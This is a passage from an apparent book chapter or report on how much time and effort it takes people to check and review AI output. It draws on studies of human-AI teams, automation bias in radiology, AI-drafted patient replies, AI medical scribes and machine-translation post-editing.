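Checking takes the least time when the analyst has a test that doesn't rely on the AI or on rereading everything. She can add up the branch sales in the draft and compare the total with the client's accounts, or run a script that compares every figure with the sales records. If the script takes her 5 minutes and catches 90% of errors, her expected time falls from 31.4 minutes to 17.8.

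The test has to be independent, though. If the AI read June's file instead of July's, asking it to recalculate the total from the same file will only repeat the mistake. A test also covers only what somebody thought to check, so the script won't detect that the draft gives the wrong cause for a fall in sales.

Some work can be judged only by a person's taste or experience. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave 20 young adults four kinds of task in Microsoft Word, each once with the Copilot assistant and once without. From most objective to most subjective, the tasks were reading comprehension from a school test (where every question has a correct answer), planning an event, writing a poem, and reflecting on a favourite film or album. With Copilot, participants reported less workload and did better on the objective tasks. They also reported less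 workload on the poem, but its quality didn't change. Copilot brought no benefit on the personal reflection.

That makes sense if only the participant's own memory can show whether a reflection is true. The AI has no access to that memory, so the participant must either supply the content or correct what the AI invents. But the study didn't measure checking separately, and some participants may have felt less workload on the reading questions because Copilot could answer them easily and they copied its answers.

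Work judged by a subjective standard can still be easy to check. Dozens of opening paragraphs would suit the analyst's report, so the AI will probably write a usable one, and she can judge it in seconds. Checking is harder when the standard is somebody else's. Neither a script nor a colleague who has never met the client can determine whether he will find a paragraph about his failed promotion tactless.

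An open-ended standard also makes it harder to know when to stop. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) compared the quality of finished work with the amount of interaction that went into it. They measured interaction in tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. For each session, they added the number of tokens the user wrote to half the number the AI wrote, since people read faster than they write. Another AI graded the results, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

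| Task | Correlation between interaction and quality |
|---|---|
| Writing the related-work section of a research paper | +0.55 |
| Planning a trip | +0.27 |
| Analysing a table of data | −0.13 |
| Making a chart to test a hypothesis | −0.48 |

Another round of conversation can nearly always add something to a related-work section, which summarises earlier research. A question about a table usually has an answer, so a long conversation about it may just mean that something has gone wrong. The correlations can't show whether the extra interaction caused the difference in quality. The first three tasks also used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind current models.

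Trip plans that earned top marks also took anywhere from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a roughly 70-fold difference. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that token counts don't capture the effort of judging whether an answer is correct. For example, an AI can write "sales fell by 14%" in a few tokens, but an analyst may need half an hour to check that.

In the chart task, participants were more confident in results that had taken more interaction, even when the quality was the same. People can apparently mistake a long exchange with an AI for checking its work.

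### When the checker could do the job herself

An analyst who has written fifty reports of the same kind knows roughly what the answer should be and where mistakes are likely, while a newcomer can only check that the AI's draft reads well. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work at least once a week, and 58 of them described obstacles to inspecting the AI's answers, such as not knowing enough about the subject.

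The best evidence that this affects results is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In the standardised units used earlier for the driving studies, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

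This average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

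They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is close to guessing when they disagree with the AI. But a person who knows birds can see when the AI has confused two species, and can also accept its help with a bird they weren't sure of.

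The meta-analysis also separated decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks, where they produce open-ended work such as text or images. The combination performed worse than the better performer by 0.27 on decision tasks and better by 0.19 on creation tasks. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

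Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks include a lot of routine work, such as boilerplate, which an AI can take over while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. The effort of checking probably contributes too. To check an AI's verdict on whether a hotel review is fake, a person more or less has to judge the review themselves, so checking takes as much effort as doing the task. With a draft text, they can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the rest.

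Few of those experiments used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer synthesis of 420 papers, covers it. The overall pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second comparison comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone.

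In the newer data, AI improved people's results most when it was better at the task than they were. This is compatible with the 2024 finding, because a weak chess player can gain a lot from a strong partner even though the pair plays worse than the strong partner would alone. The AI outperformed people on decision tasks and did about as well as they did on creation tasks.

AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work by hand. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it lags behind the best available models. Its averages mix speed, accuracy and quality, so nobody can tell from them whether AI would save time on a particular job.

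Someone who can do the task well catches more errors but saves less time by using the AI. Suppose the analyst needs 60 minutes to write the report by hand and catches 70% of the AI's errors, while a new colleague needs 120 minutes and catches only 30%. With the numbers in the first table, the AI saves the analyst 29 minutes per report and the colleague 81. The colleague has more reason to use the AI, although she misses more than twice as many errors.

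### Splitting the work and catching errors early

If a report on twelve shops has a short section for each, with its own figures, the analyst can check the sections one at a time between phone calls and correct one without touching the others. To check a recommendation about which shop to close, she has to consider all twelve together, because the recommendation depends on how they compare.

If the task can be divided, she can also keep some of it and give the AI only the parts it does well or that she can check easily. There was little research on this until recently. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments in which researchers decided in advance which sub-tasks belonged to the person and which to the AI, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In their newer synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the labour was associated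 with better results, compared both with people working alone and with whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. They treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, since studies that divide the labour may differ from the others in many ways.

Errors also take longer to fix when later work depends on them. If the AI starts from the wrong month's figures, its analysis, its recommendation and most of its text will be wrong too. The analyst might need 5 minutes to fix this before the AI begins the analysis, but 30 minutes once it has finished. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, a worker who was using Copilot to study a subject in depth complained that "inconsistencies evolve and amplify as I keep interacting with the AI".

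Longer tasks are more likely to contain an error, and an early error can affect more of the later steps. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a ten-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a fifty-step task has a 64% chance. These percentages assume that errors are independent and that the AI doesn't correct them, though current systems often do. Checking after every step would catch errors sooner, but it would interrupt the analyst fifty times in the longer task. It is usually better for her to check when the AI has produced something that much of the later work depends on, such as the figures it has gathered.

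An error that spreads may also become easier to see. A checker can miss a wrong figure for one shop in a table, but data from the wrong month might show ice cream sales collapsing in July.

The earliest error an AI can make is to misunderstand the assignment, and it can prevent this by asking a question. Imai and colleagues compared sessions that achieved high quality at low cost with sessions that did the opposite. The AI spent 44% of its turns on probing questions in the efficient sessions and 27% in the inefficient ones, and users made fewer repairs in the efficient sessions. Imai and colleagues conclude that AI agents should do more of the clarifying at the start.

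The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The AI asked about 1.8 questions per session in both groups, so questions took up a larger share of the efficient sessions partly because those sessions were shorter. Repairs also add tokens, so sessions with fewer repairs will tend to count as efficient by definition.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, although they are meant to help people see where the AI's reasoning goes wrong. In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

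Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it, so an explanation changes their choice only if it makes checking easier. Many explanations in earlier experiments didn't. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they would also have had to guess.

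In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was easy, explanations didn't change how often people accepted a wrong answer. When it was hard, people who received explanations accepted fewer wrong answers, because following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand helped more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for correct ones, which suggests that they had been choosing how much effort to make.

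If the AI tells the analyst that sales fell because the spring promotion ended, she has one more claim to check. If it links every figure to the row it came from in the sales records, she can follow the links instead of searching. If this cuts a 45-minute check to 15 minutes, the expected time for the report falls from 61.4 minutes to 31.4.

This account may also explain why the newer synthesis disagrees with the old one. Among the generative AI studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation. Perhaps more of these explanations gave people something they could verify, although the synthesis didn't test that. The maze studies are also limited because anyone can confirm that a path leads to the exit, whereas a plausible explanation of falling sales can still seem right after a careful reading and be false.

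### How workers describe the shift from producing to checking

Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use from the workers they surveyed. The workers described spending less effort on gathering information and more on verifying it. They solved fewer problems themselves, but had to fit the AI's solutions into their own work. Instead of carrying out tasks, they did what the researchers call stewardship, which means turning their intentions into instructions, steering the AI and judging the result, while remaining responsible for it.

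In most of the examples, workers said AI had reduced the effort of thinking, but it helped least with evaluation. For recalling information, workers reported less effort with AI in 72% of the ratings and more in only 4%. For evaluating and checking quality, they reported less effort in 55% and more in 16%. A lawyer said the AI tended to invent legal support for whatever he was arguing, which he had to verify by hand. Another worker found that adapting AI-written code to his own was "more effort than just doing it myself in the end".

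Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. These are self-reports, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some respondents confused less effort in general with less effort spent on critical thinking.

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) later surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer for *The Work AI Index 2026*. The workers estimated that automation with AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week making the AI usable, which the researchers call "botsitting".

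People often describe the 6.4 hours as time spent checking and fixing, but they include more than that. They correspond quite well to the terms of the cost formula:

| Activity | Hours per week | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 | Specifying |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | Checking |
| Debugging | 1.7 | Repairs |
| Cleaning up and switching between tools | 0.2 | Mostly repairs |

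Checking and fixing, narrowly defined, took about 4 hours. The largest single item was giving the AI information it lacked, such as which of several sales files was final. Debugging was the most tiring activity. According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, each additional 10% of AI time spent on debugging made workers 40% more likely to say that AI wore them out.

Glean, which sponsors the institute that ran the survey, sells an AI tool for searching companies' internal information, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that AI tools lack context. All the hours are also self-estimates, and people are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. The real saving may not be 4.6 hours a week (11 minus 6.4), because some respondents may have already done that subtraction before they answered.

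These hours don't include the formula's last term, the cost of missed errors, because it often falls on someone else. In the survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. Hinds and colleagues give the example of a junior engineer who submits a thousand lines of unchecked AI-written code at 11 p.m., and a senior colleague who spends half the next morning untangling them.

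People who said that AI improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent more of their AI time on botsitting than those who reported little benefit (40% against 33%). A lot of checking can therefore be a sign that someone uses AI well. The amount of editing is also a poor guide to how much AI helps, because a correct draft needs no edits but can still take a long time to check. In a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation, workers kept two-thirds of AI outputs with minor edits at most, made larger revisions to 27% and largely redid 5%. The amount of editing had no consistent relationship with the time they said they had saved.

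### Experienced developers in their own code

Measured times are more reliable than estimates, and the best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial mentioned earlier, in which programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

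Nearly every factor in the formula counted against the AI in this setting. The developers knew their projects well, so they worked quickly without AI, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best. The projects had high standards, many of them unwritten, which made tasks hard to specify and errors likely. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

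An automatic test would have caught only some of the problems. In preliminary work on the same projects, Becker and colleagues found that an AI agent working alone could often write code that did the main job correctly, but that it typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

Checking accounted for only part of the slowdown. Screen recordings showed that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, that is about 11 of the 119 minutes they needed with AI, so they would still have been slower if checking had taken no time. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers.

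The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. A follow-up that began in August 2025 included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits about 4% faster. Both results are uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect, but METR believes the true speedup was probably larger.

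The reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged other developers from taking part.

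Measuring how long tasks took had also become harder. Developers who set an AI agent to work often did something unrelated until it finished, and some struggled to say how long the original task had taken them. Dividing the hours between tasks is even harder for someone who runs several agents and has to read all their output.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the size of these estimates. Its staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

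## Reviewing: the AI drafts or recommends and a person approves

A reviewer reads the AI's draft or recommendation, forms a judgment, compares the two, edits and signs. Reading the AI's answer first can bias the reviewer's judgment, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see and adjust it instead of starting again. Psychologists call this anchoring.

Suppose the AI writes in a draft report that sales at one branch fell because a promotion ended. The analyst reviewing the draft only checks whether the promotion ended that month. It did, so she keeps the explanation and just changes "because" to "mainly because". If she had started from the sales records, she might have noticed that sales began falling a week before the promotion ended, and looked for another cause.

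The draft affects every step of the reviewer's work. She looks up the facts it mentions but not the ones it leaves out. It gives her one explanation when she would otherwise have had to think of several. Her judgment agrees with the draft partly because the draft shaped it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it feels. Small edits are also much easier than large ones, since rewording a sentence takes seconds and replacing an argument may take half an hour. Once she signs the report, she is as responsible for it as if she had written it.

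Anchoring on a correct draft does no harm and can help a weak reviewer. The damage depends on how often the draft is wrong and how strongly it influences the reviewer. Researchers have measured this influence most directly in radiologists.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

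| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still misread over half the mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* adds that beginners were especially likely to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a more suspicious category. Their average bias score was 4, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the two more experienced groups.

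These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they include both the harm from wrong advice and the help from right advice, though people sometimes read them as the harm alone. If an unaided beginner would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly (an invented number), right suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers interpreted 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some of these scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

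Beginners are clearly vulnerable to automation bias, but the two experiments had conflicting results on whether long experience protects people completely, and nine readers are too few to settle it. Experience probably helps because an expert forms their own answer almost as soon as they see the image, and then weighs the AI's suggestion against it.

The mammography experiment also used an unusually inaccurate AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers the within-reader comparison sound but warns against applying the percentages directly to practice. Results in real clinics could be better, because radiologists have real patients to worry about, or worse, because they may have a much more accurate AI and so less reason for suspicion.

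### Who answers first

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's estimates together with the X-ray. The others made a provisional diagnosis before revealing the AI's estimates, and could then revise their answers.

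Radiologists who gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less. The extra step didn't make them take longer, which surprised the researchers because reconsidering a diagnosis should take extra thought. These radiologists rarely revised their diagnoses when the AI disagreed, and they rated its advice as less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. They seem to have anchored on their own answers rather than the AI's.

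A 2018 study of breast ultrasound, *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, found a similar result. Readers who had just assessed a case changed the original assessment less after seeing the computer's output than readers who saw the case and the output together. The paper attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

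Whether answering first improves the final decision depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 20 yes-or-no findings, and the AI is right about 14 of them. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first and adopts it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, gets 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 6, or 12.4 of the 20 right on average. One who answers first and switches to the AI's answer 20% of the time gets 7.6 right. If the AI is right about only 6 of the 20, the radiologist who sees its answer first averages 7.6 and the one who answers first averages 12.4.

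In both cases, reviewers would do better if they deferred to the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was accurate. Those who saw the advice at once became only marginally more accurate, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also adopted its mistakes. Anchoring was minimal for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the dog, which suggests that people resist it when they have a strong enough reason to look for themselves.

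Other studies found that delaying the AI's findings does take time. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from a European radiology society, reports that in several studies of lung scans, radiologists read faster and did only slightly worse when they saw the computer's findings immediately. Prompts that force reviewers to think before they see an answer involve the same trade-off.

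An AI can also change how sure people are without changing what they decide. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then reassessed them after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to do so because they had overlooked a finding as because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI. It is reasonable to become more confident when an accurate AI has independently reached the same answer, but less reasonable for someone who saw the AI's answer first, because they may have partly copied it.

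Radiologists anchor on each other too. In Britain's breast screening service, two people read each mammogram, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that they agreed more often when the first reader was the more experienced one. The study found no harm to the service's results, but the anchoring means that a second human reader is not the fully independent check that AI is often compared with.

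### Letting the AI decide how many people look

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no cancer. In one group of the Swedish MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, so anchoring was still possible. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

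*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

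| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%, and the top of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just below that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI screening is not appreciably worse on this measure, though the lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

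The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The first two rows of the table show that AI screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. The rest of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or in some cases might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

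AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work in the trial by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That figure measures the amount of reading, not how demanding each reading felt. The reduction came mainly from removing second readers rather than from faster reading. AI that only adds findings to check can increase the work instead. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) describes a German study of prostate scans in which reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes with AI, while workload on NASA-TLX didn't change significantly.

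MASAI's good results don't contradict the mammography experiment. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors to see what happens when the AI is wrong, whereas MASAI measured the net result of all the AI's scores, right and wrong. A radiologist in MASAI could make a mistake by following the AI, and the programme could still find more cancers overall.

The remaining risk is mostly in the scans that only one person reads. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at earlier screenings. The software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, so better software hasn't yet solved the hardest cases. Another arrangement keeps both radiologists and adds the AI as a third reader whose result they can't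 see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which a high AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the radiologists from anchoring on the AI's result, at least until the discussion, but both still have to read every scan.

Anchoring can also begin before a radiologist opens an image. In Germany's mammography screening programme, radiologists could see in their case list which scans the AI had tagged as normal, and this changed how they read those scans (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

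### Drafted replies to patients

Radiologists mostly choose from a fixed set of answers, but doctors who answer patients' messages have to write their replies. In 2023, several American hospitals began giving these doctors drafts by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The doctor opens a message, sees a draft below it, and clicks either "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10,679 replies at UC San Diego Health. It compared 52 volunteer doctors, randomly assigned to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, with 70 colleagues who received none. Drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and the length of replies by 17.9%. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but that could be due to chance.

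The changes in time were small. For the doctors who received drafts first, the median time spent reading rose from 26 to 31 seconds, while the median time spent replying fell from 70 to 60 seconds, then rose to 65. The software counted everything before the doctor clicked to begin a reply as reading, so reading time covered both the patient's message and the draft. Doctors probably spent the extra reading time deciding whether the draft was any good.

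The published examples show which parts of the drafts doctors kept. In one, a patient wrote that their knee was better but their elbow hurt. The draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence about the knee, and told the patient that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been an injury. In another, the doctor kept the draft's holiday greetings and order of topics, but replaced an offer to prescribe a stronger dose with a question about side effects. Both doctors decided the medical question themselves. The drafts had more influence on the tone and topics of the replies, though the patients' own messages may have determined the topics anyway.

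Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks and compared them with their earlier records. The average time from opening a message to sending a reply didn't change significantly (259.7 seconds before, 267.9 after). But among the 73 who completed surveys both before and after, a task load score based on NASA-TLX fell from 61.3 to 47.3 out of 100, and work exhaustion also fell.

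Clinicians used the draft for only 20% of the replies that had one. This makes it hard to save time, because they also read many drafts they don't use. Suppose a draft saves a doctor 30 seconds when she uses it and takes 7.5 seconds to read when she doesn't. At 20% use, she saves an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 seconds per message and loses an average of 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 seconds, so she saves no time overall. One Stanford clinician complained of having to read the draft before starting on the request, without knowing whether the draft was appropriate.

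Use was also low in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), where 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of drafts. Better prompts had raised the figure from 12% to 20%. The system drafted replies to all messages, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave people more to review. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians in this study could save about 20 seconds per reply, but that reviewing and editing might offset the gain.

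These studies looked at early systems, and drafts that take better account of the patient's history should need less correction. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which concluded that editing a draft may still take a doctor longer than writing the reply. The researchers inferred this from differences between AI-generated replies and real ones, not from timing doctors at work, so it is weaker evidence about time than the software logs are.

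### Notes that write themselves

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Unlike an inbox draft, the note covers a conversation the doctor took part in. She remembers what the patient said and has usually decided on a diagnosis before she sees the note, so she reviews it somewhat like a radiologist who gives an answer before seeing the AI's.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to a control group that worked as usual. The two-month trial measured task load on a scale from 0 to 400, so a difference of 40 equals 10 points out of 100.

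| Compared with the control group | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (not significant) | −9.5% |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −39.9 | −31.7 (borderline) |

Doctors with DAX reported the larger drop in task load, but the software logs show no reliable time saving for them. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, which would dilute any effect on time. The doctors also knew whether they had a scribe, and people who receive a tool they hoped for may rate their work more favorably. The researchers treat the improvements in workload as preliminary because the trial's main purpose was to measure time.

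The second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues (2025), tested a scribe called Abridge with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. They started using it at different times, so the trial could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The scribe saved each clinician about 30 minutes of documentation a day and improved task load, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. UW Health calls the data "indisputable", which is too strong. Gong and colleagues had some concerns about bias, because the clinicians rated themselves and knew when they were using the scribe.

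Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of AI and workload in health care, 13 of them on AI scribes. They have moderate confidence that scribes reduce cognitive workload. When they pooled the two studies that reported the same NASA-TLX scales, effort and time pressure fell significantly, but the fall in mental demand was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Scribes may therefore reduce typing and time pressure more reliably than they reduce the thinking a task requires.

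The time an AI scribe saves on writing can also go into checking its drafts. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026) describes simulated consultations in which a scribe cut documentation time by 69%. The consultations were also shorter overall, but not by a statistically significant amount. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, mentions a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

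The same review cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to catch. A doctor can see a wrong dose on the page and correct it, but if the note leaves out a patient's remark about chest pain, she has to remember the remark without a prompt. Remembering is harder if she leaves the notes until the evening, after twenty other patients.

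### Correcting machine translation

Translators have reviewed machine output, which they call post-editing, for much longer than doctors have. Researchers have studied post-editing closely because software can record every keystroke and pause. In *Repairing Texts* (2001), Hans Krings distinguished three kinds of effort: temporal (how long the work takes), technical (how much the translator types) and cognitive (how much thought the work needs). These categories are still standard. Researchers usually estimate cognitive effort from pauses and eye movements.

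In *Post-editing Effort of a Novel With Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (Toral, Wieling and Way, 2018), six professional literary translators translated parts of a fantasy novel from English into Catalan. They translated from scratch, edited the output of a statistical system, or edited the output of a neural system, the type that was replacing statistical systems.

| Compared with translating from scratch | Statistical system | Neural system |
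|---|---|---|
| Translation speed | +18% | +36% |
| Keystrokes | −9% | −23% |
| Number of pauses | −29% | −42% |
| Length of each pause | +14% | +25% |

With the neural system, translators paused 42% less often but 25% longer each time, which suggests that their total pausing time fell by a little over a quarter. Translators who start from scratch stop briefly and often to find the next phrase, while those who correct a draft make fewer but longer stops because they have to read a whole sentence, compare it with the original and decide whether to keep it. Longer pauses don't necessarily mean that the work is harder, and counting only the pauses would suggest that it had become much easier.

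Better output reduced all the totals here, but it doesn't always reduce effort. Krings found that translators needed more mental effort for machine output of medium quality than for bad output. A translator can easily delete a hopeless sentence, but has to work through a half-right one to find which parts are right. A reviewer can see at once that a very bad draft is useless, so the checking term in the cost formula is small.

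The effort of correcting a machine translation depends on the type of errors as well as their number. In *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing Effort*, Daems and colleagues (2017) recorded the keystrokes and eye movements of students and professional translators. Coherence errors, shifts in meaning and sentence structure problems were good indicators of effort, and different errors affected different measures of it. Correcting a shift in meaning may take only a few keystrokes, such as adding a missing "not", but the translator has to understand both the source sentence and its translation to notice it. Experience made less difference than the researchers had expected.

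In a pilot eye-tracking study by Carl and colleagues (2011), *The Process of Post-Editing*, people correcting machine output directed more of their gaze at the translation than people translating from scratch did, naturally enough, since they already had a translation to read. How often they look back at the original matters, because a fluent mistranslation looks fine until the translator compares the two.

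Translators also anchor on the machine's wording, but the result isn't necessarily worse. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) tested professionals translating from English into Arabic, French and German. Those who corrected machine output finished faster and produced better translations than those who worked unaided, and their translations stayed closer to the machine's version. The machine was far less skilled than the translators, but it gave them usable sentences that they were skilled enough to repair. This fits the earlier findings on expertise.

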